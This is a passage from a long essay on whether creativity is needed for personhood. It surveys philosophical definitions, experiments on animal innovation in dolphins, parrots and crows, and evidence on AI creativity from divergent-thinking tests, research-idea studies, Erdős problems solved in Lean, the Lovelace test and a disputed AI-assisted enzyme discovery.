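Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had before. Brainard argues in *What is Creativity?* that creativity requires only the first kind of novelty. In Brainard's example, a child comes up with a joke about a baseball player who went to jail for stealing second base. The joke is old, but the child was still creative if they thought of it without help. The first kind of novelty is also more relevant to personhood, since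 a child's moral standing can't depend on whether someone else has already made the same joke.

The value condition is harder to define. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject it. They cite Nikola Tesla's idea for a camera that would photograph thoughts by recording images on the retina. The idea was creative but false, and it led to nothing. They also cite a serial killer who devises ingenious ways to stalk people, and his creativity only makes his actions worse.

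Brainard replies that Tesla came to understand what would be possible if his assumptions were true, and that the killer came to understand how to catch his victims. She concludes that creativity always has epistemic value, the kind that knowledge and understanding have, even when it is bad in other ways. This preserves the value condition but makes it very easy to meet, since almost any deliberate attempt at something new will teach a person something. Researchers who study animals usually apply a cruder standard, such as whether the act gets the animal food.

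Hills and Bird also regard creativity as a lasting trait, whereas Brainard thinks it belongs primarily to processes. She imagines a teenager, Ted, who watches short videos all day, makes one original and funny video of his own, and then goes back to watching. Ted has done one creative thing without being a creative person. If personhood requires only the capacity to create, Ted's video shows that he has that capacity, and a single invention could show the same of a crow.

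### Combining ideas, exploring rules and changing them

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. A person can combine familiar ideas, explore what existing rules or methods allow, or change the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, illustrate all three kinds with Velcro. In 1941 the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral became fascinated by the burrs that stuck to his trousers and his dog. He combined the idea of a burr with manufactured materials, then explored the possibilities and switched from cotton, which wore out, to nylon. Velcro changed what clothing designers could do, which is arguably an example of the third kind. But Currie and Turner doubt there is a neutral way to decide whether a new fastener changes the rules enough to count. If only inventions as important as agriculture or printing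 qualify, hardly anyone has been creative in this way.

Requiring persons to be able to change the rules would therefore be either very demanding or very vague. Combination and exploration are easier to recognise, and nearly all proposed examples of animal creativity are of these two kinds.

### Pearls, dollhouses and curiosity

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that only agents can be creative. An oyster can produce a new and beautiful pearl, but we don't think of the oyster as creative. The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes give a similar reason: we praise people for being creative, and it makes no sense to praise something that isn't responsible for what it does. Matthew Kieran gives the example of a stroke patient whose movements happen to leave beautiful patterns. The patient isn't creative in the way an artist is when she aims at such patterns and could have made different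 ones.

Gaut thinks a creative agent must act with what he calls flair. As Paul and Stokes explain it, the agent must have a purpose, understand the materials or subject, judge when a rule applies, and know when to continue, change course or stop.

Brainard's *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* describes two carpenters who build dollhouses. The first copies an elaborate plan from a library book, and the second starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Both act on purpose and produce something lovely, but only the second is creative. Gaut can explain the difference because he holds that nobody who is being creative can know in advance exactly what they will make and how. Brainard also argues that the second carpenter is creative partly because she wants to find out what she can build. On this view, creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to gain knowledge, understanding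 or something similar.

This condition seems too strong. A prisoner who knots a rope out of bedsheets and shoelaces may care only about getting out, yet his rope could be very creative. Brainard could answer that the prisoner wants to know how to escape, so he is curious. But by that standard, a hungry dog is curious about where its dinner is, and the condition excludes very few animals. She accepts that many animals are curious and that curiosity doesn't seem to need much intelligence.

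Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, take up the idea, which they trace to a tradition in India, of judging creativity by how making something changes the maker. Writing a novel, for example, might change the novelist's view of her father. Only something with a self can change in this way. Gabora and Bach define a self as a bounded, self-organising and self-preserving agent that is distinct from its surroundings but interacts with them. They conclude that current AI systems are tools, partly because these systems don't repair their own hardware or defend their own picture of the world.

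### When "creative" already means "person"

Suppose someone argues that chimpanzees are not persons because they can't create. A critic describes a chimpanzee that invented a new way of getting at termites. The first speaker replies that this isn't real creativity, because chimpanzees have no values of their own for their work to express. The argument now depends entirely on whether chimpanzees have such values, so no invention could make a difference to it.

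The more a definition of creativity requires of the creator, the closer "whatever creates is a person" comes to being true by definition. Gabora and Bach say that asking whether an AI is creative leads to asking whether it has a self. Their definition of a self is fairly modest, since it counts the clotting of a wounded mouse's blood as self-preservation. They add that humans have a second kind of self, a view of the world that people repair when something contradicts it. This second kind is closer to what Locke required of a person.

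Brainard's account of agency also includes responsibility for the creative work, and she considers two views of what that requires. One, which she takes from Gary Watson, requires the work to reveal what its maker stands for. The other, from Susan Wolf, requires the maker to be able to perceive, understand and appreciate the world as well as we can. Wolf thinks this ability separates us from machines and lower animals. If she is right, a crow can't be creative in this sense whatever it builds, so experiments on crows can't show whether they are creative in this sense. A test for this kind of creativity would also test for most of what people mean by "person".

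Gaut's definition creates a second overlap, because it requires flair, and flair requires understanding. On his definition, a being that understands nothing can't be creative, so anyone who requires persons both to understand and to create counts understanding twice.

None of this makes every person creative by definition. Someone could have values, a self and a good grasp of the world without ever having a new idea. The more a definition of creativity requires, the easier it is to find a person who doesn't meet it. A toddler who makes up a song probably meets the simple definition, but she may not meet a richer one that requires the song to show what she stands for.

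### Whether evolution is creative

The simple definition avoids the circle but may be too broad, because it also covers evolution, which has produced an enormous number of new things that people value. Currie and Turner argue that we should call evolution creative. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the group of horned dinosaurs that includes *Triceratops* and evolved a wide variety of horns and frills.

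Currie and Turner find counterparts of Boden's three kinds in biology. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Mutation and selection explore the possible forms of a body, rather as de Mestral tried out materials. Occasionally a change such as the evolution of many-celled bodies makes a new range of forms possible. They answer the objection that mutation is random, like paint spilled on a canvas, by saying that mutation often seems not to be random, and that evolution as a whole isn't random in any case, because selection favours variants that suit their surroundings.

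They also accept that evolution deserves no praise, since it has no goals or understanding. In their view, humans use purpose and understanding to create, but it doesn't follow that everything creative must. They compare purpose and understanding with imagination, which Gaut himself considers a common but not essential means of creating.

If Currie and Turner are right, creativity isn't sufficient for personhood, since evolution isn't a person. It could still be necessary. They concede that there might be two concepts of creativity, one for agents and one that also covers natural processes, and that choosing between one concept and two is partly a matter of taste. The most useful concept for testing animals should exclude evolution and the oyster without assuming that the animal is responsible or has a human sort of self. Biologists who study animal innovation have proposed a definition that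 does roughly this.

In 2007 Grant Ramsey, Meredith Bastian and Carel van Schaik defined innovation as the process that generates in an individual "a novel learned behavior" that isn't simply a result of social learning or environmental induction. An inherited behaviour, such as feigning a broken wing, doesn't count because it isn't learned, and neither does one that an animal has merely copied. Environmental induction means the surroundings prompt the behaviour in more or less any member of the species, as when the first snow of winter makes every dog in the street roll about. The definition doesn't require the behaviour to be useful or the animal to have a self.

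### Dolphins that had to do something different

In the 1960s, trainers at an oceanarium in Hawaii showed visitors how to begin training a dolphin. They used a rough-toothed dolphin called Malia, and picked a new behaviour to reward in each of four daily shows. Malia then began to offer behaviours of her own. Pryor and Chase (2014) report in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* that she coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, and later drew long curves in the silt on the bottom with her fin.

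Karen Pryor and her colleagues set out to repeat this with Hou, a young female with no experience of experiments, and published the results in 1969 as "The Creative Porpoise". They planned to reward a new type of movement in each session. When Hou did something the trainer judged to be new, the trainer blew a whistle and gave her a fish. Any movement outside normal swimming could count. Two other people watched, one through the glass below the water.

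At first Hou mostly repeated herself. When the trainer stopped rewarding her for leaping smoothly in and out of the water, she went on leaping in a fixed pattern 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. On the sixteenth day she became very active as soon as the trainer appeared. She did one kind of mid-air flip 44 times and added three movements nobody had seen her make before, including an upside-down slap of the tail. The training ended after 33 sessions, when her movements had become too complicated for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

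Behaviourists have often cited the study as proof that an animal can learn to be original if it is rewarded for originality. Holth (2012) re-examined the original report in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and questioned this conclusion. Animals generally vary their behaviour more when rewards stop, so Hou might have varied her movements whenever an old trick failed to earn a fish, without having learned that new tricks would. The trainers also sometimes had to reward old behaviour to keep her going. Still, on the sixteenth day she started varying her movements immediately, which suggests that she had learned something specific to these sessions.

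How new the movements were also depends on what they are compared with. Hou's movements were new for her but normal for her species, while Malia's were unlike anything the trainers had seen in any dolphin.

Later studies have used more animals but an easier task. Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, tested 12 bottlenose dolphins in Honduras. At a hand signal, a dolphin had to do anything it hadn't already done in that session. The session ended after three failures in a row. The dolphins were right 47 per cent of the time and performed an average of 3.4 different behaviours before a repeat, though one dolphin once performed 12.

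Most of what the dolphins did came from tricks they already knew. In the test sessions the researchers analysed, only four behaviours were truly new, each from a different dolphin. Three involved releasing bubbles in an unusual way. The fourth dolphin, Tilly, lay back in the water as she had learned to do, but added an unlearned behaviour by letting her tongue hang out. This is a very small example of combination in Boden's sense.

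Hill, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Killer whale innovation*, gave nine killer whales a similar task, and they were right 89 per cent of the time. The scores aren't comparable, because the whales could reuse an earlier behaviour as part of a longer sequence and the dolphins mostly couldn't. Hill and colleagues also compared the whales' scores with a chance level of 50 per cent, which is far too low. If an animal knows N behaviours and picks one at random on each of n turns, the number of different behaviours it can expect to show is

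N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^n]

An animal choosing at random from 50 behaviours would perform about 15.2 different ones in 18 turns, so it would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Real animals have favourites, which make repeats more likely, so the whales may well have been keeping track of what they had done. But a high score on this task is mainly evidence of a large repertoire and a decent memory. Hill and colleagues report that four whales each performed one or two behaviours outside their trained repertoire, though the same study's separate count of untrained actions is zero.

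None of these tasks required the behaviour to be useful. A dolphin that blows three slow bubbles meets the standard definition's condition of novelty, but it's unclear what use the bubbles have beyond earning the dolphin a fish.

### Boxes with four ways in

In a puzzle-box test, a new behaviour is clearly valuable if it solves the puzzle. In 2011 Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave kea (New Zealand parrots) and New Caledonian crows a clear box with food in the middle. A bird could get the food by pulling a string, opening a window, rolling a ball down a tube or poking with a stick. Once it had mastered one method, the researchers blocked that method, and the bird had to find another.

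One of the six kea and one of the five crows mastered all four methods. The kea found two or three methods within their first ten trials, while the crows found fewer than one on average. The successful kea learned to use the stick, which is awkward with a curved beak and which researchers had not reported in kea before.

Blocking a method is a good way to separate flexibility from habit, because a bird that can only repeat what has worked will fail. But it doesn't show whether a bird found a new method by insight or by accident while handling the box. Kea pull and bite at almost everything, so they were likely to hit on several methods by accident, whereas the crows were warier of the strange box. A shy crow might have been able to work out all four methods but never tried them. The test therefore measures boldness and curiosity along with any inventiveness. If Brainard is right that curiosity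 is part of creativity, the test should measure some of this.

### Bins in Sydney

Researchers rarely see a wild animal do something for the first time, so they usually have to infer that a behaviour is an innovation. Ramsey and his co-authors suggested looking at how common the behaviour is in different places and within one group, whether it resembles other things the animals do, how its frequency changes over time, and what captive members of the species do. A behaviour that appears in a single valley and spreads from there is more likely to be an innovation than one that every population shares, which is probably inherited or easily prompted.

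Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney fit the second pattern. They open household rubbish bins by prising up the lid and walking along the rim until the lid flips over. Barbara Klump and colleagues asked residents where they had seen this, and reported in 2021 that it had spread from three suburbs before 2018 to 44 by the end of 2019. The way it spread suggested that birds were copying their neighbours, and birds in different areas used somewhat different techniques.

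These bins are too recent for cockatoos to have evolved a way of opening them, so at least one bird must have worked it out. But most bin-opening cockatoos probably learned from others, so by the 2007 definition they haven't innovated. Such a survey can show that a species produces inventors, but not which birds they are. This is a serious limitation when asking whether a particular bird can create.

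Researchers who follow individuals for long enough can sometimes see more. Anne Russon and colleagues spent 1,397 hours watching how 41 rehabilitated orangutans used water. As Pryor and Chase describe the study, the team identified 44 variants and counted 18 of them as innovations. These were generally small changes to existing habits. Some began by accident or through other orangutans' influence, and others began when an orangutan put an old behaviour to a new use or worked something out alone. Many human inventions start in the same ways, so these origins are no reason to deny that an orangutan has created something.

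### Betty's hook

The most famous apparent invention by an animal happened during an experiment on choosing tools. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave two captive New Caledonian crows, Betty and Abel, a straight wire and a hooked one. The food was in a small bucket at the bottom of a tube, and the birds needed the hook to lift the bucket by its handle. On one trial Abel took the hooked wire away, and Betty wedged one end of the straight wire, bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

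The researchers then gave the birds only straight wire. Betty bent it and retrieved the food in nine of ten valid trials. As far as they knew, she had never seen anyone bend wire, and her only experience with flexible material was about an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Her species was known for making hooked tools from twigs, but bending a tool into shape seemed to be her own idea.

In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows also bend their tools. The birds made tools from plant stems in field aviaries, and some wedged or held down one end and bent the shaft, much as Betty had done with her wire. The movement is part of the species' normal behaviour.

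Betty had been caught in the wild as a young bird, so she might have bent twigs before she reached the laboratory, or she might have inherited a tendency to bend them. Either way, bending the wire had looked like an invention but was at least partly an old habit applied to a new material. That makes it much less surprising than it was in 2002, though it may still have been creative in Boden's weakest sense, as a new combination of wire, bending and bucket.

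The later discovery doesn't rule out that Betty had some idea what she was doing. In 2006 Weir and Kacelnik reported that she had found new ways to bend strips of aluminium, and that when she needed a straighter tool, she modified the strip appropriately on four out of five trials, which a fixed habit of bending doesn't explain. But they thought the details of her behaviour left it uncertain whether she understood the problem. In a 2009 study by Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery, captive rooks also bent wire into hooks. Rooks don't appear to use tools in the wild, so they probably have no natural habit of bending them, but these rooks had already used ready-made hooks.

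### What has to be known before an act counts as new

Betty's case shows how much information a claim of novelty needs. Researchers have to know at least the following:

- what other members of the species do, including things they do rarely or only with particular materials;
- what this individual has done, handled and watched before, ideally since birth;
- whether the same act would turn up anyway from an animal that was fidgeting or frustrated.

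The first item is never complete, because nobody can watch a whole species. In 2012 Auersperg and colleagues described Figaro, a captive Goffin's cockatoo that bit long splinters off a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts. At the time, nobody had recorded tool use in wild members of his species. In 2021 Mark O'Hara and colleagues reported that two wild-caught birds had made and used sets of wooden tools to open a fruit stone. This weakens the case that Figaro was the first of his species to make tools, but much less than the evidence from wild crows weakened the case for Betty. Most of the other wild-caught birds didn't make tools, so the skill doesn't seem to come automatically to Goffin's cockatoos, and Figaro had nobody to copy.

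An incomplete record can also lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that, because an act is common in a species, no individual ever worked it out for itself. Nearly all human children learn to stack one object on another to reach something, and some presumably discover this alone. By Boden's first standard, those children have been creative, even though the result is ordinary. To establish this for a crow, researchers would have to raise the bird without demonstrations, record what it handled, and see whether it found the solution when it needed one, not only during play.

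Human children also do surprisingly badly at Betty's task. In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a pipe cleaner and a bucket in a tube. Children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook, although even the youngest could easily make one after watching someone else. Children did not do as well as adults until about age eight. If personhood required inventing a hook, nearly all four-year-olds would fail, even though many make up stories and games that no crow could follow.

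## Whether AI systems create, and where their ideas come from

Researchers could in principle record everything a crow has seen and handled, but it is much harder to say what is new to a large language model, which has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its output can still be new to the world. In 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sentence nobody had written before, and it described two unicorns dancing beneath a "cotton candy sky". She accepted that language models can make new and valuable things, but argued that they lack the agency and curiosity that creativity requires.

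One of her doubts about the models of that time is now out of date. She cited Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4's biggest limitation was the lack of anything like a scratchpad for working through a problem before answering. Newer models routinely write out long chains of reasoning first. That doesn't show that they want to find anything out, but it makes their ideas worth testing on harder problems than drawing unicorns.

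### Unusual uses and unrelated words

AI systems do best on psychologists' tests of divergent thinking. In *The Originality of Machines*, Erik Guzik and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the verbal half of the Torrance tests, on which Duff's patients with amnesia had averaged the 3rd percentile. The test's publisher scored eight sets of the model's answers and placed them in the top 1 per cent of a national sample of students for both originality and number of ideas. If these scores tracked personhood, GPT-4 would have had a better claim to it than the patients, which hardly anyone believes.

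In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of original uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Six people rated the answers. The chatbots scored higher on average, partly because many people gave some poor answers and the chatbots rarely did. But the best human ideas equalled or beat the chatbots' best.

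The largest comparison used a task that a computer can score. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the program uses the first seven valid ones. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have lists that point in similar directions. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is

100 × the average of (1 − cos θ) over the 21 pairs

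where θ is the angle between the two lists in a pair. "Cat" and "dog" have a small angle between them, so they lower the score, while "cat" and "treaty" raise it.

Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than any of the models, and the top tenth had a higher average still.

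GPT-4 also repeated the same words across its lists. It put "microscope" in about 70 per cent of them, while the most popular word among people, "car", appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of theirs. The scoring doesn't detect this because it only compares words within a list. Running a model 500 times is therefore more like asking one person 500 times than like asking 500 people. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared 22 models with 102 people and found that the models' answers resembled one another more than the people's did, so using several models helps less than one might expect.

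This repetition matters if we want varied ideas, but it is weak evidence that a model can't create. Someone with severe amnesia who heard the same question every morning might give the same clever answer each time.

A more serious weakness of these tests is that psychologists have published them, with sample answers, for decades. A model that suggests making a suit of armour from cardboard boxes may have read the idea somewhere, so we can't tell from its score whether it invented the idea or recalled it.

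### Research ideas that experts rated blind

Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) tested a harder task in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a research project on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias in language models or improving their mathematics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in one style, so that the style wouldn't reveal whether a person or the system had written them, and 79 experts reviewed them.

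On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only a little above the middle of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed on which proposals were best and worst only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The system also had to generate about 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 5 per cent were distinct.

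A proposal can sound original without leading to good research, so in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either an AI or a human. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

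This shows that a novelty rating given to an untried idea is unreliable, and more so for AI ideas than for human ones. The AI may still have had good ideas, since its projects ended up roughly level with those of trained researchers. The experiment included only 43 projects, too few to detect small differences, and it tested a model from 2024. Later models may choose their ideas better.

### Problems that nobody had solved

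Open problems in mathematics avoid some of this uncertainty. A proof is either valid or not, and a valid proof is new to the world if nobody had solved the problem before.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues them. In August 2026, 652 were still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 of these for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

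Problem 1 on Bloom's site concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections of members have the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number is 8 in the first and 7 in the second. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI hadn't yet released solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

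Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Across all its attempts it solved five problems, including Problem 1, where it disproved Erdős's conjecture. This cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried them, and two others in only one of three attempts. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

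The score underestimates the model's mathematical ability because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages of ordinary prose. The Lean version, written later, ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the prose proof could cite. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the unit distance result among the "significant autonomous contributions" that AI had made to mathematics by July.

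In October 2026 OpenAI published more results from an unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), they included over 700 proofs and solved many of the 68 problems at once. By 29 October, humans and machines had solved a total of 17.

Some of these results have had more outside checking than others. For its own runs, Epoch uses a separate program that accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated problem from permitted axioms. Bloom also reviewed the problem statements that Epoch had itself translated into Lean, since a correct proof of a mistranslated statement would not solve the original problem. For OpenAI's solutions, Epoch links to the Lean proofs, which anyone can run through a checker. Many of OpenAI's other papers also come with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an October 2026 article from The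 Next Web, reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to read the papers containing those results line by line.

A machine check also can't show whether a proof contains a good idea. When Epoch announced the first five solutions, it said that mathematicians still had to digest them.

### Designers, training data and users

A system's new output shows creativity only if the idea came from the system. With AI, the idea might instead have come from the designers, someone whose work was in the training data, or the user.

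The user's contribution is often the easiest to see. The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andy Strominger gave ChatGPT a problem about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. It had stumped him and his collaborators, and the system solved it after 12 hours of processing. Strominger didn't have the answer, but he and his colleagues contributed to the discovery by finding a question that was worth asking and had an answer. The same applies to the 68 Erdős problems, which Erdős posed or studied and Bloom selected.

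Borrowing from the training data is harder to detect. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. They found that 24 per cent either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. Reviewers who only rate novelty can easily miss such borrowing, because no one knows all the literature of even a small field.

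The models Epoch had tested by late October couldn't have memorised the proofs. No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, and Epoch notes that none of these models had a published training cutoff later than June. The models could still have drawn on partial results, and during each attempt they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

It would be unfair to discount AI systems' ideas because they draw on earlier work. Human mathematicians also draw on papers they have read, and de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from burrs. Originality depends on whether someone else had already taken the step that solved the problem, and finding all the ingredients in earlier work doesn't show that anyone had.

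Hassabis has suggested a stricter test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A model that succeeded would have found the theory for itself, even though we already know it. The experiment would be hard to run because much less text survives from before 1911 and a modern editor's footnote could reveal the theory.

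### The Lovelace test

The idea that a machine's inventions belong to its designers goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001) turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A system passes if:

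- it produces some output;
- it does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a chance hardware fault;
- its designers, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built Brutus, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. Some of the stories could pass for human work, but Brutus fails the test because its designers knew how it put a story together.

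The test made sense for programs like Brutus, whose designers wrote the rules. Language models learn from data, and Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, notes that even the developers of such systems don't understand their detailed workings. A chatbot that repeatedly gets the same sum wrong meets all three conditions if nobody can explain why. The test as stated doesn't require the output to be good. Adding that requirement would exclude the wrong sum, but not a well-written routine letter of complaint.

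The result also depends on what counts as an explanation. If the designers may explain any output by saying "it learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next", no language model passes. Requiring them to trace each step would let nearly everything pass, because they can explain very little that way.

Whichever standard we choose, a system's test result can change even though the system hasn't. The network that learned modular addition did something its trainers couldn't explain until Nanda's team worked out its rule. On the stricter standard, it would have passed the test before their analysis and failed afterwards. Fernandez explains why we are tempted to take back the credit. On that view, an output looks creative partly because we can't tell when a procedure will produce it, so spelling out the procedure makes the output seem less creative even if nothing else has changed.

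Explaining an output is also different from being its source. Nanda's team could explain how the network added, but they hadn't given it the rule. Similarly, neuroscientists who someday explained how a composer's brain had produced a symphony wouldn't have written the symphony themselves.

The test is more useful when a designer can trace the idea to something they put in the system, such as a plot outline in Brutus, because that shows the idea was the designer's. So failing the test can be informative, but passing it proves little, as with Descartes's tests on Newman's reading.

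### The enzyme that two groups found

In September 2026, a dispute broke out over a discovery that might have come from any of these sources. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that its model had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". A few days later, a researcher in Copenhagen said his group had been studying the system for years.

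Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that some 950 agents, or copies of the model working on their own, spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report for the scientists to review.

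The pattern comes from bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory experiments by Anthropic's scientists then indicated that the repeats produce several separate short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Parts of the finding were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described such an enzyme in one of these viruses, along with a neighbouring stretch of non-coding DNA. Anthropic claims that Claude recognised the repeats in a stretch like this and connected them with the enzyme and a partner gene.

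The Copenhagen researcher, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, says his group had made this connection too. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He also says his group used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

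Anthropic replied that it didn't know of any earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he wasn't accusing the company of deliberately taking his work, adding, "I cannot demonstrate that." NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work. Anthropic has an interest in its own account, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

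There are at least three ways the finding could have come about, and each has different implications for whether Claude was creative:

- **Mestre's drafts reached the model in training.** The central idea would then have been his, even if no one at Anthropic knew it.
- **Anthropic's scientists gave more guidance than the announcement suggests.** Mestre thinks this more likely than a leak. The credit would then belong partly to them.
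- **Claude found the pattern independently.** Mestre's group would still have been first, but the idea would have been new to Claude.

The question of who was first matters most to the scientists but least for personhood, as with the child who reinvents an old joke.

Some evidence favours the third possibility. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They trace this recognition to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the model noticed the pattern in the data. But the evidence doesn't explain why the agent considered the pattern important, and a model that had read about the system could also notice the repeats.

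Claude had almost certainly learned from its training data that repeats near a gene can matter, because recent textbooks cover the history of CRISPR. This doesn't count against Claude's creativity, since a human expert would have learned the same thing from those textbooks.

If Anthropic allowed it, an independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts. Researchers could also test whether a model whose training ended before he uploaded the drafts can find the pattern. If it can, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery, but if it can't, it might simply be a weaker model.

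Experts also disagree about how much imagination the search required. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at an "imaginative breakthrough". He noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that the system had to judge for itself what was interesting. Both descriptions fit what Boden calls exploration, because the agents had to decide for themselves which of 3,500 enzymes to examine further but didn't change anyone's idea of what an enzyme could be.

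### Deutsch's answer to Altman

Even if Claude made that choice unaided, people had told it to look for enzymes. Deutsch would object to this far more than to any borrowing. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", so a test that supplies the problem leaves out the most important thing to test for.

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that a general intelligence has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. An Erdős problem does have such a criterion, because Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. On his view, Astra's proofs would therefore resemble a chess engine's checkmates, however hard the mathematics was.

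He illustrates the difficulty by imagining disobedience as a school subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. Pupils would presumably get extra credit for not turning up, but someone who stays away to earn the credit is doing what the school wants, so the test rewards obedience. He also objects to Turing's test. It needs a judge who can think, and he sees no reason to expect that programs that take a judge longer to identify are closer to being people.

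Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the quantum gravity case that Deutsch said would convince him. Altman imagined a GPT-8 that reconciled quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The explanation matters to Deutsch because he thinks we recognise people as general intelligences "by telling their story".

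This looks like a test, since one outcome would persuade Deutsch and others wouldn't. He can reply that it isn't a fixed test, because nobody could write the marking scheme in advance, and another machine might convince him with a different problem and a different story. That distinction is fair, and it means he accepts evidence but objects to standard examinations. But it leaves the decision to the opinion of a judge, who can be fooled by the story.

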